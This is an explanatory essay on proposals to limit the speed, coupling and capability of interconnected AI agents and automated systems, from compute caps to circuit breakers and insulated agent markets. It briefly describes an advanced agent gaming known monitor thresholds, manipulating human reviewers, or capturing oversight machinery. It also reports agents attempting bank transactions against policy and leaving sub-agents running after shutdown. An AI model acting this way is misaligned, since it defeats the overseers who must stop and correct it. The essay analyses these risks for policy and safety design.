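# Limiting the Speed and Complexity of Interconnected Automated Systems: Proposals and Objections

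## What it means to limit connected automated systems

A limit on connected automated systems is a rule that restricts how fast the systems may act, how tightly they may be linked, or how capable and independent they may be. The systems have different owners and include trading programs at rival firms, neighbouring power grids, the radars and missile batteries of separate military services and, increasingly, AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and take actions through software tools with little human direction. The researchers, regulators and campaigners who propose limits worry that such systems can pass on a fault or an overreaction faster than anyone can follow. The 2010 "flash crash" in US share prices made this worry familiar.

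### Separate owners, joint behaviour

Engineers call such an arrangement a system of systems. Its parts have separate owners and operators, each part is useful alone, and no single operator controls their joint behaviour. The usual definition, from Mark Maier's *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems* (1998), requires operational and managerial independence. Operational independence means that if the whole is taken apart, each part must still do something useful for its own customers. Managerial independence means that the parts actually run on their own, and each owner acquires and manages its part at least partly for its own purposes. Maier disliked the established name and suggested "collaborative systems", because the whole exists only as long as the owners keep choosing to take part.

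Neither test depends on size or distance, which earlier writers had treated as defining features of such systems. An air-defence network passes if its radars, missile batteries and command centres can and do operate independently, even if all of them are on one ship. A single missile fails, however intricate it is, because its motor and sensor do not operate independently. A network spread over hundreds of square miles also fails if one organization buys and runs all of it and removes whatever would let the parts work alone.

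An everyday purchase can meet both tests. Suppose a customer tells a shopping agent to buy a discounted washing machine before a sale ends at midnight. The agent places the order, and a payment service passes the charge to the customer's bank. The bank's fraud filter, a program that scores each payment for signs of theft, declines the charge because it is unusually large. The agent's developer has programmed it to persist after a refusal, so it tries again, then splits the charge in two, then tries another shop. Because card thieves produce much the same pattern, the filter's score rises with every attempt. After a dozen attempts, the filter freezes the account, and the customer's rent payment bounces the next morning.

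Every component in this invented case worked as its owner intended. The developer had never seen the filter's rules, the bank did not know it was dealing with a persistent program, and the payment service had no reason to look into either. The problem was a feedback loop, in which a system's output returns as its input. This loop was positive, meaning that it amplified a change, because declines led to more attempts, which led to more declines. (A negative loop corrects a change, as a thermostat does.) The bounced rent was a small cascade, a failure that spreads from one system to others through the links between them.

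*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute study for the Australian government, describes a larger version, in which many agents respond independently to the same signal at the same moment and the resulting surge destabilises the platform they all use. Agents built on the same underlying AI model are especially prone to this because they share blind spots and make mistakes together. Maier noted that the Internet's traffic rules, an older technology, are prone to similar collective effects, and that engineers had to choose the settings carefully to keep the network from collapsing.

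Who could impose a limit on such a system depends on how much central authority it has. *Systems Of Systems*, an overview from the engineering association IEEE, describes four grades. "Virtual" systems have no central authority, "collaborative" ones coordinate voluntarily, "acknowledged" ones have agreed objectives and limited authority, and "directed" ones are centrally managed. Reid and colleagues draw a similar scale for AI agents, in which one organisation governs every agent, several organisations accept common rules, or the agents meet on the open internet under no shared authority. The washing-machine purchase does not fit neatly anywhere on this scale, because the bank and the payment service presumably have a contract with each other, but neither has one with the agent's developer.

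Maier concluded that when the parts are highly independent, a designer of the whole can design only the interfaces, the points where one system meets another. Designers who try to control more than that will fail because they lack the authority. The bodies that oversee the Internet, for example, set communication standards and leave the machines to their owners, and the main sanction against a site that misbehaves is that large networks refuse to carry its traffic. Maier also adopted an older engineering maxim that both the greatest leverage and the greatest dangers lie at the interfaces.

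### Speed, coupling and sophistication

A rule could break the washing-machine loop by slowing the attempts, cutting a link, or restricting what the agent may do. Each limits something different, and proposals often conflate them.

Speed is the easiest property to measure. A rule can cap the number of actions per second or set a minimum latency (the time between an event and the system's response to it). Safety depends on how much happens before a person can step in, which is roughly the rate of action multiplied by the time the person needs. If an agent makes two payment attempts a second and a bank employee needs five minutes to notice and react, the agent will make 600 attempts in that time. A cap of one attempt a minute would reduce that to five, though it would not make the attempts more sensible.

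Coupling is how quickly and strongly a change or failure in one system affects another. A rule can restrict the number or kind of links between systems. Reid and colleagues define a link broadly, as any channel through which one agent affects another, including a direct software request, a message or a file that both can read and write. This breadth makes links hard to count. Two agents that never exchange a message may still affect each other through a price or customer rating that both read, and a list of permitted connections will not include that link.

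Limits on the kind of link are easier to enforce, and US banks began imposing them in the autumn of 2026. *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026), from the payments news site PYMNTS, reports that within one week in October, big banks settled on similar rules that let an outside AI agent see a customer's accounts but not move money on its own. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* reports that banks had detected agents inside customer accounts, some of them attempting transactions against policy. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately verify the detections.

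System owners differ in which links they allow. JPMorgan Chase blocks AI agents that shop with a customer's card number, while agents already make purchases with cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). A post on the technology forum Slashdot, *Will AI Bots Ever Catch on for Online Shopping?* (2026), noted that American Express warned customers in late November that agents using their logins might lose access, while Walmart welcomes agents on its site. Banks have voiced concern about fraud and exposed card details, Revell (2026) reported in *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*. These cases are decent evidence that an owner can restrict one kind of link to its own system, but it is too early to tell whether such restrictions prevent cascades.

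Sophistication, meaning how capable and autonomous the connected systems are, alone or together, is the hardest of the three to pin down. There are at least three candidates for a measure:

- Computation. A compute cap is a legal maximum on the computation used to train or run an AI model. Computation is countable, but it is an indirect guide to what a system can do once someone connects it to a bank.
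- Autonomy. Reid and colleagues use the word for how independently an agent acts without human intervention. A rule could fix how many steps an agent may take, or how much it may spend, before it must pause for a person's approval.
- Permitted functions. Reid and colleagues call the set of tools, permissions and systems within an agent's reach its action space. A rule can shrink that set, for example by letting a shopping agent fill a basket and leaving payment to the customer.

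One could also test capability directly. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of tasks that AI agents can finish on their own with 80 percent success, based on how long a human professional would need. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, where a program can check the answer, so the results may be a poor guide to how an agent will behave in a negotiation or a market.

In practice, limiting one of these quantities can also limit another. A forced delay on payments slows the agent and loosens the coupling between agent and bank, because a fault takes longer to spread from one to the other. But the quantities can also vary independently. A very capable agent may have no links outside one company, and a crude program with a fast connection to a market can do a lot of damage.

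### Standing limits, circuit breakers and kill switches

Rules also differ in when they apply. A standing limit, such as the cap of one payment attempt a minute, applies all the time. This means it works even if no one recognises an emergency, but it slows harmless purchases as well as harmful ones.

A circuit breaker slows or pauses activity only after it crosses a set threshold. The payment service might suspend an agent's purchases for ten minutes after five declines in a row. This leaves ordinary shopping alone, but Reid and colleagues call choosing the threshold "non-trivial". A breaker with too low a threshold interrupts customers who have merely mistyped a number, while one with too high a threshold may not act until the account is already frozen. Usage of the term varies, and Reid and colleagues count hard caps on each agent's rate of action, use of resources and calls to software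 tools as circuit breakers, alongside market-wide pauses. A cap that is always in force fits better under standing limits, because it applies without an unusual event to trigger it.

A kill switch stops a system altogether, whether a person or an automatic trigger operates it. Reid and colleagues describe supervising agents that have started other agents to do part of the work. If an operator shuts down the supervisor, the agents it started may keep running with no one monitoring or controlling them. Stopping an agent also does not undo what it has already done. Once an agent has sent money or data to another organisation, the sender cannot reverse the transfer alone, and recovery depends on how quickly customer service or the courts act.

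### Wiener's warning and Perrow's accidents

A human-operated kill switch also depends on someone knowing in time that they should use it. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who had popularised cybernetics, the study of control and communication, saw this difficulty in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), when the best learning machines played checkers. He was answering the common reassurance that people can always step in and correct machines because people build them.

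Wiener accepted in his reply that people can in principle come to understand any machine they make. But they may understand it only long after it has finished its task, when criticism is useless. To correct something, a person must know what it is doing and be able to change it. Wiener compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has sound muscles but cannot stand because he no longer senses the position of his body. When a machine handles incoming data faster than people can, he wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off."

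Not all of Wiener's examples involved great speed. In one, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum output, and its owner goes bankrupt from unsold stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener was concerned with the mismatch in speed, and he expected similar problems wherever two controllers work together on very different time scales, whichever is faster. He proposed that human understanding keep pace with machine performance, and that people be quite sure of the purpose they put into a machine they could not interrupt. Later proposals accept his account of the problem but would slow the machine down instead.

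Wiener mostly had one machine and its operator in mind. The sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1999, first published in 1984) examined how the parts of a large system interact. Perrow argued that two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling, together make a major accident almost inevitable over time, whatever precautions people take. A system is interactively complex when no single operator can immediately foresee the consequences of an action. It is tightly coupled when a process, once started, has to finish within a certain time, so there is little slack and no chance to pause or reorder the steps.

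Either property can occur without the other. The encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* describes a dam as tightly coupled but easy to understand. It describes a university as full of unexpected interactions but loosely coupled, because someone can replace an absent teacher and a dean can delay or retract a bad decision. A nuclear plant has both properties. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, four failures coincided. Three of them had happened before, and the operators could easily have dealt with any one alone. Together, the failures produced correct but misleading readings, the operators responded as they had been trained to, and more than half of the reactor core melted.

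In Perrow's account, complexity lies in the connections between parts rather than in the sophistication of each part, so a few dozen simple programs can interact in ways that none of their makers foresaw. His account also raises a problem for systems of systems, because tight coupling calls for fast decisions by someone who can see the whole, and where the owners are separate, there may be no such person. Perrow's advice is to abandon systems that could kill hundreds of people at once, scale them back sharply, or redesign them with simpler interactions and looser coupling, though other safety researchers dispute the pessimism behind it. Fairly modest changes can loosen coupling. Air traffic control, for example, became less tightly coupled once rules on separation and narrow routes kept aircraft further out of one another's way.

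Critics make two main objections to limits. The first is that a limit removes some of a system's benefits along with the danger, because speed, tight coupling and autonomy are often what make the system cheap and useful. The second is that nobody can enforce the limits, because no authority can set a common rule or shut down an offender when systems have many owners, some of them in rival countries or unknown to one another.

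## The proposals: what each would limit, and how

The strength of either objection depends on the limit. An online marketplace could cheaply, and on its own authority, make energy contracts wait ten minutes before they take effect. A worldwide ceiling on the computation behind AI models would need agreement between rival governments. The civilian proposals are spread across the range between these two cases, and they vary widely in detail. One gives figures backed by a scheme of legal liability. Another is a single sentence in a list of controls. A third is a central bank governor's call for an AI "kill switch", a phrase that comes from a headline.

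### Delays before a purchase takes effect

Reid and colleagues make the simplest proposal for limiting speed. Where agents from many organisations trade in a shared market, they suggest mandatory delays between an agent's decision and the resulting market action. The delay would give sellers, regulators and other agents more time to respond, and it would slow and damp any feedback loop. The proposal is brief and doesn't specify how long the delay would last or whether an agent could change its decision while waiting. The delay would always apply, and Reid and colleagues place it in the market's infrastructure, so the market's operator would impose it on everyone. Their reason is that no single agent has enough information about the whole market to judge when to hold back.

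They illustrate the danger with a market in which a few sellers offer similar insurance or energy contracts and many consumers have agents that shop for them. One seller cuts its price, and the agents all switch to it. The seller raises its price in response to the surge, so the agents all move to the next cheapest seller, which then raises its price too. Suppose, to use invented figures, that agents and sellers each take one second to react, so that each cycle takes two seconds. The cycle could then repeat 1,800 times in an hour. If every switch had to wait ten minutes, it could repeat only about six times, and the sellers' staff would have a fair chance of noticing the problem during the first cycle.

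Slowing the loop does not necessarily reduce the swings, though. If all the agents act on the same price, wait the same ten minutes and arrive at the same seller together, each cycle moves as many customers as before. A uniform delay reduces the swings mainly when someone uses the time, for example if a seller announces that it has little capacity left or an agent checks the price again before committing. So it matters a good deal whether an agent may withdraw during the wait.

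Reid and colleagues also list "clearance periods", which do allow for withdrawal. These are cooling-off periods before a transaction becomes final, during which the people or firms behind the agents can step in. In their example, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. Partway through several days of negotiation it realises that it meant $10,000, and it lowers the figure in its own access system. The agent, which checked its authority only once, at the start, closes a deal above the new limit. By the time anyone notices, a seller in this position may have shipped the goods or hired subcontractors. A cooling-off period would let the buyer catch the mistake. (So would an agent that asked for confirmation before signing, as Reid and colleagues point out.)

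A clearance period slows only the step that binds the parties and lets them negotiate at machine speed. It is a narrower limit than a general delay, and marketplace members would probably accept it more readily. For large or irreversible purchases, Reid and colleagues would go further and require a person to approve the deal, which they acknowledge would reduce speed and scale. They leave the length of the period and the threshold for a large purchase to whoever writes the rules.

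Their circuit breakers would act on totals across a whole population of agents. In the insurance market, the operator would track how many customers switch between providers and how closely the agents' actions correlate, then pause or slow activity when those measures look dangerous. For a shared resource, such as a daily pool of credits for an outside software service, the operator would watch total consumption. As consumption passed successive thresholds, the operator would first slow service, then pause it for everyone. The breakers would use totals because each separate switch or request looks ordinary. The entries name no thresholds, and "recommendation" may be too strong a word for any of these controls, because Reid and colleagues offer them as options and expressly make no policy recommendations.

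### Walls and gateways between agents

The most extensive set of limits on coupling comes from *Distributional AGI Safety*, a 2025 paper by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They have a different worry, which is what connected agents might become able to do. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI system that can perform any task that people routinely perform. Most safety research assumes that a single developer will build AGI as a single system. They argue that it could instead appear first as a "patchwork" of many narrower agents that pass tasks to one another and together do what none of them could do alone.

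Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report. One agent takes the request and assigns the work. A second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes and runs code to find trends. The first agent then assembles the result. Testing any one of these agents alone would not reveal an ability to produce financial analysis. If thousands of agents with different owners were connected in this way, general ability might emerge without anyone having built or noticed it. Tomašev and colleagues say that their proposals are meant for a much larger future network, and that the safeguards have to be ready before it exists.

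The first line of defence is insulation. Agents would trade with one another inside a controlled market, separate from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. They would fetch outside data only through approved gateways, and a person would check their outputs, such as payments or code to be run, before these affected anything outside the market. The restriction would always be in force. It resembles a stricter, more general version of the rule under which US banks let outside agents view accounts but not move money.

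Completely insulating a market of agents would be safest, but the market would be nearly useless because its agents could not affect the outside world. Tomašev and colleagues use the term "leakage problem" for the risk that a failure or a dangerous capability could get out through any of the channels that make the market valuable. They propose a partly open market in which the operator defines, monitors and controls every channel. They acknowledge that the weak point is the person who reviews requests, since a highly capable system might manipulate that person or send more requests than anyone could read. For now, they suggest building small prototypes for narrow uses to see which designs work.

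The market would also be divided internally, with agents that run code in one sub-market and agents with access to data in another. An agent in the first could call an agent in the second only through a monitored gateway with deliberately high "friction". This would reduce coupling by removing direct links and slowing those that remain. Tomašev and colleagues do not specify how slow the gateway should be or who should monitor it.

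Charging for each interaction could also reduce traffic between agents. Sending one more message costs an agent almost nothing, so it can negotiate by brute force, query a service many times a second or keep probing a counterpart for weaknesses. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a tiny tax on each interaction between agents, modelled on the taxes on financial transactions that the economist James Tobin proposed to discourage rapid speculation. They give no rate, but at a tenth of a cent, chosen here for illustration, a negotiation of twenty messages would cost two cents, while an agent that checked a price a hundred times a second would pay $8,640 a day.

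The tax would discourage waste more effectively than panic selling, because in a crash the agent that sells first may save its owner far more than a tenth of a cent, or even a dollar, and so will pay the tax. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that micro-taxes have "risks or downsides" but don't list them. They give more detail on a related fee for agents that clutter a shared database. The fee would rise with the share of an entry that repeats existing ones, so an agent whose submission was 95 percent redundant would pay a lot, while one with new and verifiable information would pay very little. They add that some databases benefit from repetition, and that each use would need its own way of estimating the information's value.

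Taxes of this kind, like limits on each agent's rate of action, only work if agents can be identified. Otherwise an owner could spread the same activity over many accounts and stay under the limit on each. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore require every agent entering the market to have a permanent cryptographic identifier tied to the verified legal identity of its owner. Any agent that it created would be traceable in the same way.

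### What sets off a breaker, and what happens next

Tomašev and colleagues also propose circuit breakers, in addition to the walls and taxes. Of the civilian proposals, the circuit breakers come closest to an operating procedure for a network of agents.

The procedure starts with automated monitoring. Besides volatility and general indicators of systemic risk, the monitors would look for three patterns:

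- A rapid rise in the frequency of transactions between agents. This is the signature of a feedback loop, although a popular sale would produce it too.
- One group of agents taking an abnormal share of a resource.
- A high rate at which agents create new tools. A new tool can extend what every agent connected to it is able to do, so this metric concerns capability as much as speed.

When a metric crosses its threshold, the market first responds locally, automatically raising transaction costs or limiting the rate of requests for the fastest agents or the affected sub-market. If that is not enough, the responses escalate, up to a pause on all "non-essential" activity across the system. A halt automatically sends the anomaly to analysts, and the market resumes full operation once they have classified it and, if necessary, contained it.

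The local step is attractive because it lets the operator act early on weak evidence without stopping everyone. If the alarm is false, a few busy agents lose some time. The top step is much less clear. Somebody has to decide beforehand which activity is essential, and in a market with many owners, each will have a view about whether its own activity qualifies. The analysis also has no deadline. A pause that lasts until people understand an unfamiliar failure could be long, and the pressure to reopen early would grow the longer it lasted.

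A halt must also reach any helpers that a supervising agent has started. Tomašev and colleagues propose that the market track every process an agent has started or delegated, so that an authorised overseer can interrupt all of them. They would also add a procedure for resuming safely if the interruption was a mistake.

Other triggers concern sophistication. The monitors would watch for an agent or group that monopolises computing power, an agent that generates new agents at a high rate, and a sudden jump in success on benchmark tasks. The response is to quarantine the agents concerned and impose strict quotas on their resources. In an emergency the operator could also disable whole classes of tools, such as those that let an agent modify itself, or slow down all interactions between agents. A jump in benchmark results could just mean that a developer had released a better model, which happens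 often. For this trigger to be usable, someone would need to specify how large a jump is abnormal, and for how many agents at once.

The proposals give no numbers for these triggers or for the circuit breakers, and Tomašev and colleagues argue that at least some of the numbers should be kept secret. They cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people aim at it. An advanced agent that knew the threshold for a transaction burst could keep its own bursts just below it. They therefore want the conditions for intervention to change over time and stay hidden from participants, as with financial audits. Reid and colleagues say the same about breakers on shared resources. Secrecy would burden honest owners, who cannot design an agent to stay within a limit they do not know and will find it hard to dispute a suspension.

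Tomašev and colleagues want certified human overseers, spread over several independent bodies with the power to investigate and intervene. Automated systems would help the overseers handle more traffic than people could follow. They accept that enforcement needs some central machinery, and that whoever captured it, whether a powerful company or the agents themselves, could switch the safeguards off or turn them against others. No such market exists yet on any scale, and they say many of the measures still need developing.

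### Ceilings on computation

The only figures attached to any of these limits come from Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. Aguirre wants governments to rule out superintelligence, which he regards as uncontrollable, and to keep companies from building full AGI unless they can show that they can control it. Capability is hard to define in law. He therefore proposes to limit computation, which regulators can count in floating-point operations, or FLOP, the elementary steps of a computer's arithmetic. There would be two caps:

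- At most 10²⁷ FLOP in total may go into any output of an AI model, a count that includes training.
- A model may run at no more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second as it produces its outputs.

Both caps are starting values that governments could adjust. A system running continuously at the maximum speed would take almost four months to perform 10²⁷ operations. Developers would have to start reporting at a hundredth of either cap, which is 10²⁵ FLOP in total or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. At first they would submit good-faith estimates every quarter. Later, each output of a model would carry cryptographic proof of the computation used to produce it. A standards body, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, would set the rules for counting operations.

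These are standing limits, and Aguirre wants them hard and unambiguous. The countries that host AI systems would impose them under an international agreement that includes at least the United States and China, once each had decided for its own reasons not to build superintelligence. He would limit computation rather than software because software costs nothing to copy and crosses borders easily, while the specialised chips are scarce, expensive and made through a very narrow supply chain. Checking compliance would involve only a handful of large companies, and part of the enforcement could be built into the chips.

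Keep the Future Human acknowledges drawbacks to its caps on computation. As chips improve, the same caps will apply to smaller and smaller clusters of machines, perhaps eventually to a single processor. As algorithms improve, developers will get more capability from the same computation, so the caps may have to come down or may stop mattering. Some people will object to the surveillance. Aguirre also calls computation a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. He concedes that unless the cap is quite low, it probably will not prevent an AGI powerful enough to disrupt society.

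For that reason he pairs the caps with a liability rule, which comes closer to limiting sophistication directly. A system that is highly capable, general and autonomous would carry strict liability, under which those responsible pay for harm even if nobody can prove they were careless. A system that clearly lacks one of the three properties would face only the more usual fault-based liability. A self-driving car, for instance, is autonomous but narrow, and a very knowledgeable system that only answers questions is not autonomous. Companies would therefore have a strong financial reason to leave one property out. Judges could also order a halt to dangerous training or operation, and licences would set stricter conditions at higher levels of capability.

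The cap on running speed limits arithmetic rather than actions, so it may not resolve Wiener's mismatch between machines and people. A simple program can place thousands of bids a second with so little computation that it never comes near the limit. Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future* puts an auction-bidding program among the least problematic kinds of AI. That seems right for one such program, but it is less reassuring about a market full of them, since on Perrow's account simple parts can interact in ways that no one expects.

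The same chapter recommends composite systems, in which several AI models and ordinary programs work together while people monitor them. No component would be close to AGI, and only the whole would be both very general and very capable. Aguirre's proposal resembles what Tomašev and colleagues fear, but their concern is with systems that nobody designs, and they agree that developers who assemble such a system on purpose have the chance to build in safeguards.

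The caps leave a gap when connected models have separate owners. Aguirre intends the limit on running speed to cover connected models as a single system, but it is not obvious how to decide which models belong to that system. Suppose a thousand agents with different owners each run at 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Together they reach the cap of 10²⁰, yet each runs at a tenth of the level at which its owner would have to report anything. Regulators would need to know who is connected to whom as well as how much each owner computes, and the caps alone do not provide that information.

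The proposals also differ in principle on whether to publish the thresholds. Aguirre needs public, exact figures because rival governments will not accept a limit they cannot verify. Tomašev and colleagues want the thresholds to be hidden and to change. I think both are right for the kind of limit they propose.

A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP achieves its purpose even if a developer stops just short of it, but a thousand agents that each stay just below a trigger may together produce the surge the trigger was meant to catch.

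### Stopping a whole market

Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, noted in the speech *Agents of change* that trading firms so far use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. She said that if AI agents respond alike to the same trigger, they could amplify price swings in a market already under stress. She asked whether the financial system could observe and contain such behaviour, as well as whether each firm uses its own models well.

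The Bank is running simulation experiments with Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, to learn which features of an agent's design lead to herding. Breeden said this work could also explore remedies, such as building public policy goals into agents' objectives. It could also examine "whether guardrails are needed", similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, to limit or stop trading across a market when faulty AI models cause a meltdown. Computer Weekly's headline, *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026), sounds firmer than her remarks. She raised the guardrails as a question for research and gave no threshold, operator or date.

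Exchanges already pause trading when prices move far enough, whatever the reason. A guardrail specifically for faulty AI would be harder to operate, because someone would have to establish during a crash that AI was the cause. The exchange could instead halt only the orders that come from AI agents, but telling which orders those are would again require reliable identities. Breeden did not discuss these choices. She did say that a human check on every action by an agent is unlikely to be realistic, which makes some automatic limit more appealing.

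Three months later her superior, the governor Andrew Bailey, called for rigorous tests before and after a model's release to ensure that "intervention is both possible and effective", as quoted in Ingham (2026), *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant*. He was worried about advanced models that improve themselves, a process he compared to "a closed loop in which the model progressively governs itself". The phrase "kill switch" in the title of Popowicz (2026), *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, makes his proposal sound as if it goes further than hers, but the remarks quoted in Ingham are about testing. Bailey thought formal regulation might follow in time but should not come first, a preference reflected in the title of Harding (2026), *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor*.

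Bailey's proposal would have someone demonstrate that people can still intervene, which any kill switch presupposes. It would not restrict speed, links or capability. The idea is sound, since an untested switch is worth little, but the loop he described runs within the development of a single model. A test on one model will not reveal what happens to other firms' systems that depend on it when someone turns it off.

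### Few numbers

Only Aguirre's two caps have figures. Some of the omissions are reasonable, since a delay that suits an energy contract would be absurd for a share order, and a secret threshold cannot appear in a public paper. But many of the figures are missing because nobody has yet done the work to set them, and their absence makes the proposals hard to judge. Unless a proposal specifies the length of a delay, nobody can estimate what the delay would cost or test whether it gives a person enough time to react.

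| Proposal | What it limits | Figure | Standing or triggered | Who would operate it | How far worked out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction delays (Reid and colleagues) | Speed of market actions | None | Standing | Operator of the shared market | One sentence in a list |
| Clearance periods (Reid and colleagues) | Speed at which deals become final | None | Standing | Operator of the shared market | One sentence and an example |
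| Circuit breakers on switching and shared resources (Reid and colleagues) | Rate of activity across all agents | None | Triggered | Operator of the shared market | Two short entries |
| Insulated markets and gateways (Tomašev and colleagues) | Coupling | None | Standing | Market operator, with people checking outputs | Main features described, design still open |
| Micro-taxes (Tomašev and colleagues) | Rate of interaction | None | Standing | Market operator | One short paragraph |
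| Tiered circuit breakers (Tomašev and colleagues) | Rate of activity, locally or everywhere | None | Triggered | Automated monitors and certified overseers | Triggers and responses named, no thresholds |
| Capability restrictions (Tomašev and colleagues) | Sophistication | None | Triggered | Automated monitors and certified overseers | Triggers and responses named, no thresholds |
| Cap on total computation (Keep the Future Human) | Sophistication, by proxy | 10²⁷ FLOP | Standing | Governments, under an international agreement | Detailed, with reporting rules and liability |
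| Cap on running speed (Keep the Future Human) | Rate of computation | 10²⁰ FLOP per second | Standing | Governments, under an international agreement | Detailed, with reporting rules and liability |
| Market-wide limit or stop (Breeden) | Trading | None | Triggered | Not named | A question under study |
| Tests that people can intervene (Bailey, quoted by Ingham) | Nothing directly | None | Before and after release | Not named | A general call |

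## What theory says about delay and coupling

Models show which quantities the outcome depends on and how some limits backfire. A delay can hold up corrections as well as errors, and separating systems can keep healthy ones from absorbing another's losses. But no model can supply the missing figures, because the right delay for an energy contract, for example, depends on facts about that market.

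### An error that grows while people react

An error can compound, as when agents keep buying and relisting a mispriced contract. If the error doubles every T seconds and someone needs D seconds to notice and correct it, it grows by a factor of 2^(D/T) in that time. With a correction time of 60 seconds, an error that doubles every 10 seconds doubles six times and reaches 64 times its original size, while one that doubles every 30 seconds doubles twice and reaches 4 times its original size.

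A compulsory wait of 20 seconds in each round would make that difference. It slows the loop by a factor of three and cuts the final error by a factor of sixteen, because the growth compounds. (The payment attempts in the washing-machine example came at a steady rate, so a cap reduced them only in proportion.)

The wait achieves more when the loop is fast to begin with. If the error doubled every second, the formula would give 2⁶⁰, more than a billion billion, so in practice the error would grow until the agents ran out of money or customers. The 20-second wait would hold it to about sevenfold growth. If the error took ten minutes to double, it would grow by about 7 percent before the correction, with or without the wait. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) includes a far slower harm, the gradual polarisation of society through social media, among systemic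 risks, along with sudden blackouts. A delay of seconds or minutes would not affect that polarisation.

Only the ratio of D to T matters, so a rule that slows everything equally achieves nothing. If the error doubles every 30 seconds and the correction now takes 180, the error again grows to 64 times its original size. A milder version could easily arise by accident if a person still reacts within a minute but the order to cancel the bad trades has to wait in the same 20-second queue as everything else. The error would then grow more than sixfold instead of fourfold. It would make sense to let cancellations and stop commands skip the queue.

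Better monitoring could shorten D instead. On this arithmetic, cutting D from 60 seconds to 20 has the same effect as tripling T, which is a fair argument for improving the monitors and leaving the agents unchanged. The strength of that argument depends on how many readings a monitor needs to tell a real problem from noise.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) works through such a case. The paper is preliminary, and Nagaraj and Lee, who both work in the US Federal Reserve System, write in their own names. A trading agent starts to drift towards its borrowing limit, which it will reach in 20 seconds. A monitor takes a reading every tenth of a second. The readings are noisy, so the monitor needs about 35 of them to raise an alarm while keeping false alarms rare. That takes 3.5 seconds, and the brake takes another twentieth of a second. By then the agent has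 used less than a fifth of its margin. If the monitor takes a reading only every 30 seconds, 35 readings take more than 17 minutes, and the agent crosses the limit long before the alarm.

Nagaraj and Lee require detection and reaction together to finish before the drift reaches the limit. They call this the Nyquist condition, after the signal-processing rule for how often one must sample a signal to capture it. A speed limit on the agent also helps meet the condition, by giving the monitor more time. If a rule slowed the drift tenfold, the agent would need 200 seconds to reach its limit, and a monitor that took a reading every five seconds would catch it with about 25 seconds to spare. For reversible harm, a slower agent and a faster monitor are substitutes, and the choice depends largely on cost.

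### When the delay falls on the correction

Many loops reduce errors instead of amplifying them, and delay can destabilise these. The textbook model from control theory is a single equation:

x′(t) = −k · x(t − τ)

Here x is the error, k is the strength of the correction, and τ is the age of the information the correction uses. The error changes at a rate proportional to its size τ seconds ago, in the opposite direction. It dies away only if k times τ is less than π/2, or about 1.57.

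At exactly that value, the correction runs a quarter of a cycle late. It is strongest as the error passes through zero, so it drives the error past zero to the other side, and the swings continue forever at the same size. With a longer delay, part of each correction enlarges the error.

Suppose a program in an electricity market steers the price back towards its proper level, correcting a tenth of the observed error every second, so that k is 0.1. If its data are 10 seconds old, k times τ is 1. The price overshoots, but each swing is less than a quarter the size of the last, and the market soon settles. If a regulator then adds a 10-second delay, the data are 20 seconds old when the program's orders take effect, and k times τ is 2. Each swing is now nearly twice the size of the one before, with about 75 seconds between peaks. A real price would not swing without limit, because buyers or generators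 would eventually drop out, but by then the delay would already have caused a crisis.

If the program halves the strength of its correction, k times τ falls back to 1 and the swings die out, though more slowly than before. Anyone who imposes a delay therefore needs the owners of the correcting programs to retune them, but in a system of systems the regulator may not know who those owners are.

In the insurance market where every agent switches to the cheapest seller, a seller's price rise acts as a correction because it steers customers away from a crowded seller. The correction fails because every agent responds to it fully and at once, and a compulsory wait delays that response without weakening it. Getting the agents to respond less sharply, for example by having each one switch only some of the time, would address the cause more directly.

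The effect of a delay therefore depends on which feedback loop it slows. Delaying purchases that chase a rising price should steady the market, while delaying the sellers who would bring that price down should destabilize it. But the same program can both correct and amplify a price movement. A trading agent that buys when a price dips helps correct the fall. If its losses later trigger an automatic sale, however, it amplifies the fall. A uniform delay slows both actions, so the net effect has to be measured, which the record of real trading halts allows.

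### How far a failure spreads

Failures need links between systems, as well as time, to cascade. R is the average number of further failures that each failure causes. In the simplest model, it equals the number of links from a failed system multiplied by the chance that the failure passes along any one of them. For a system with 15 links, R is 0.9 if that chance is 6 percent and 1.5 if it is 10 percent.

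If R is 0.9, one failure causes an average of 0.9 more in the first round, 0.81 in the second and about 0.73 in the third. The average total, including the original failure, is 1/(1 − R), or 10 failures. If R is 1.5, the average number of new failures grows each round and reaches about 58 in the tenth. The formula sets no limit on this growth, which ends when there are no more systems for the failure to reach.

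Even then, whether a failure cascades depends on chance. Nagaraj and Lee use a standard model with random links between agents, in which a large outbreak reaches a share S of the network that satisfies S = 1 − e^(−RS). When R is 1.5, S is about 58 percent. The chance that a single failure starts a large outbreak is also about 58 percent, so roughly four times in ten the failure dies out and the operators may conclude that their network is safe.

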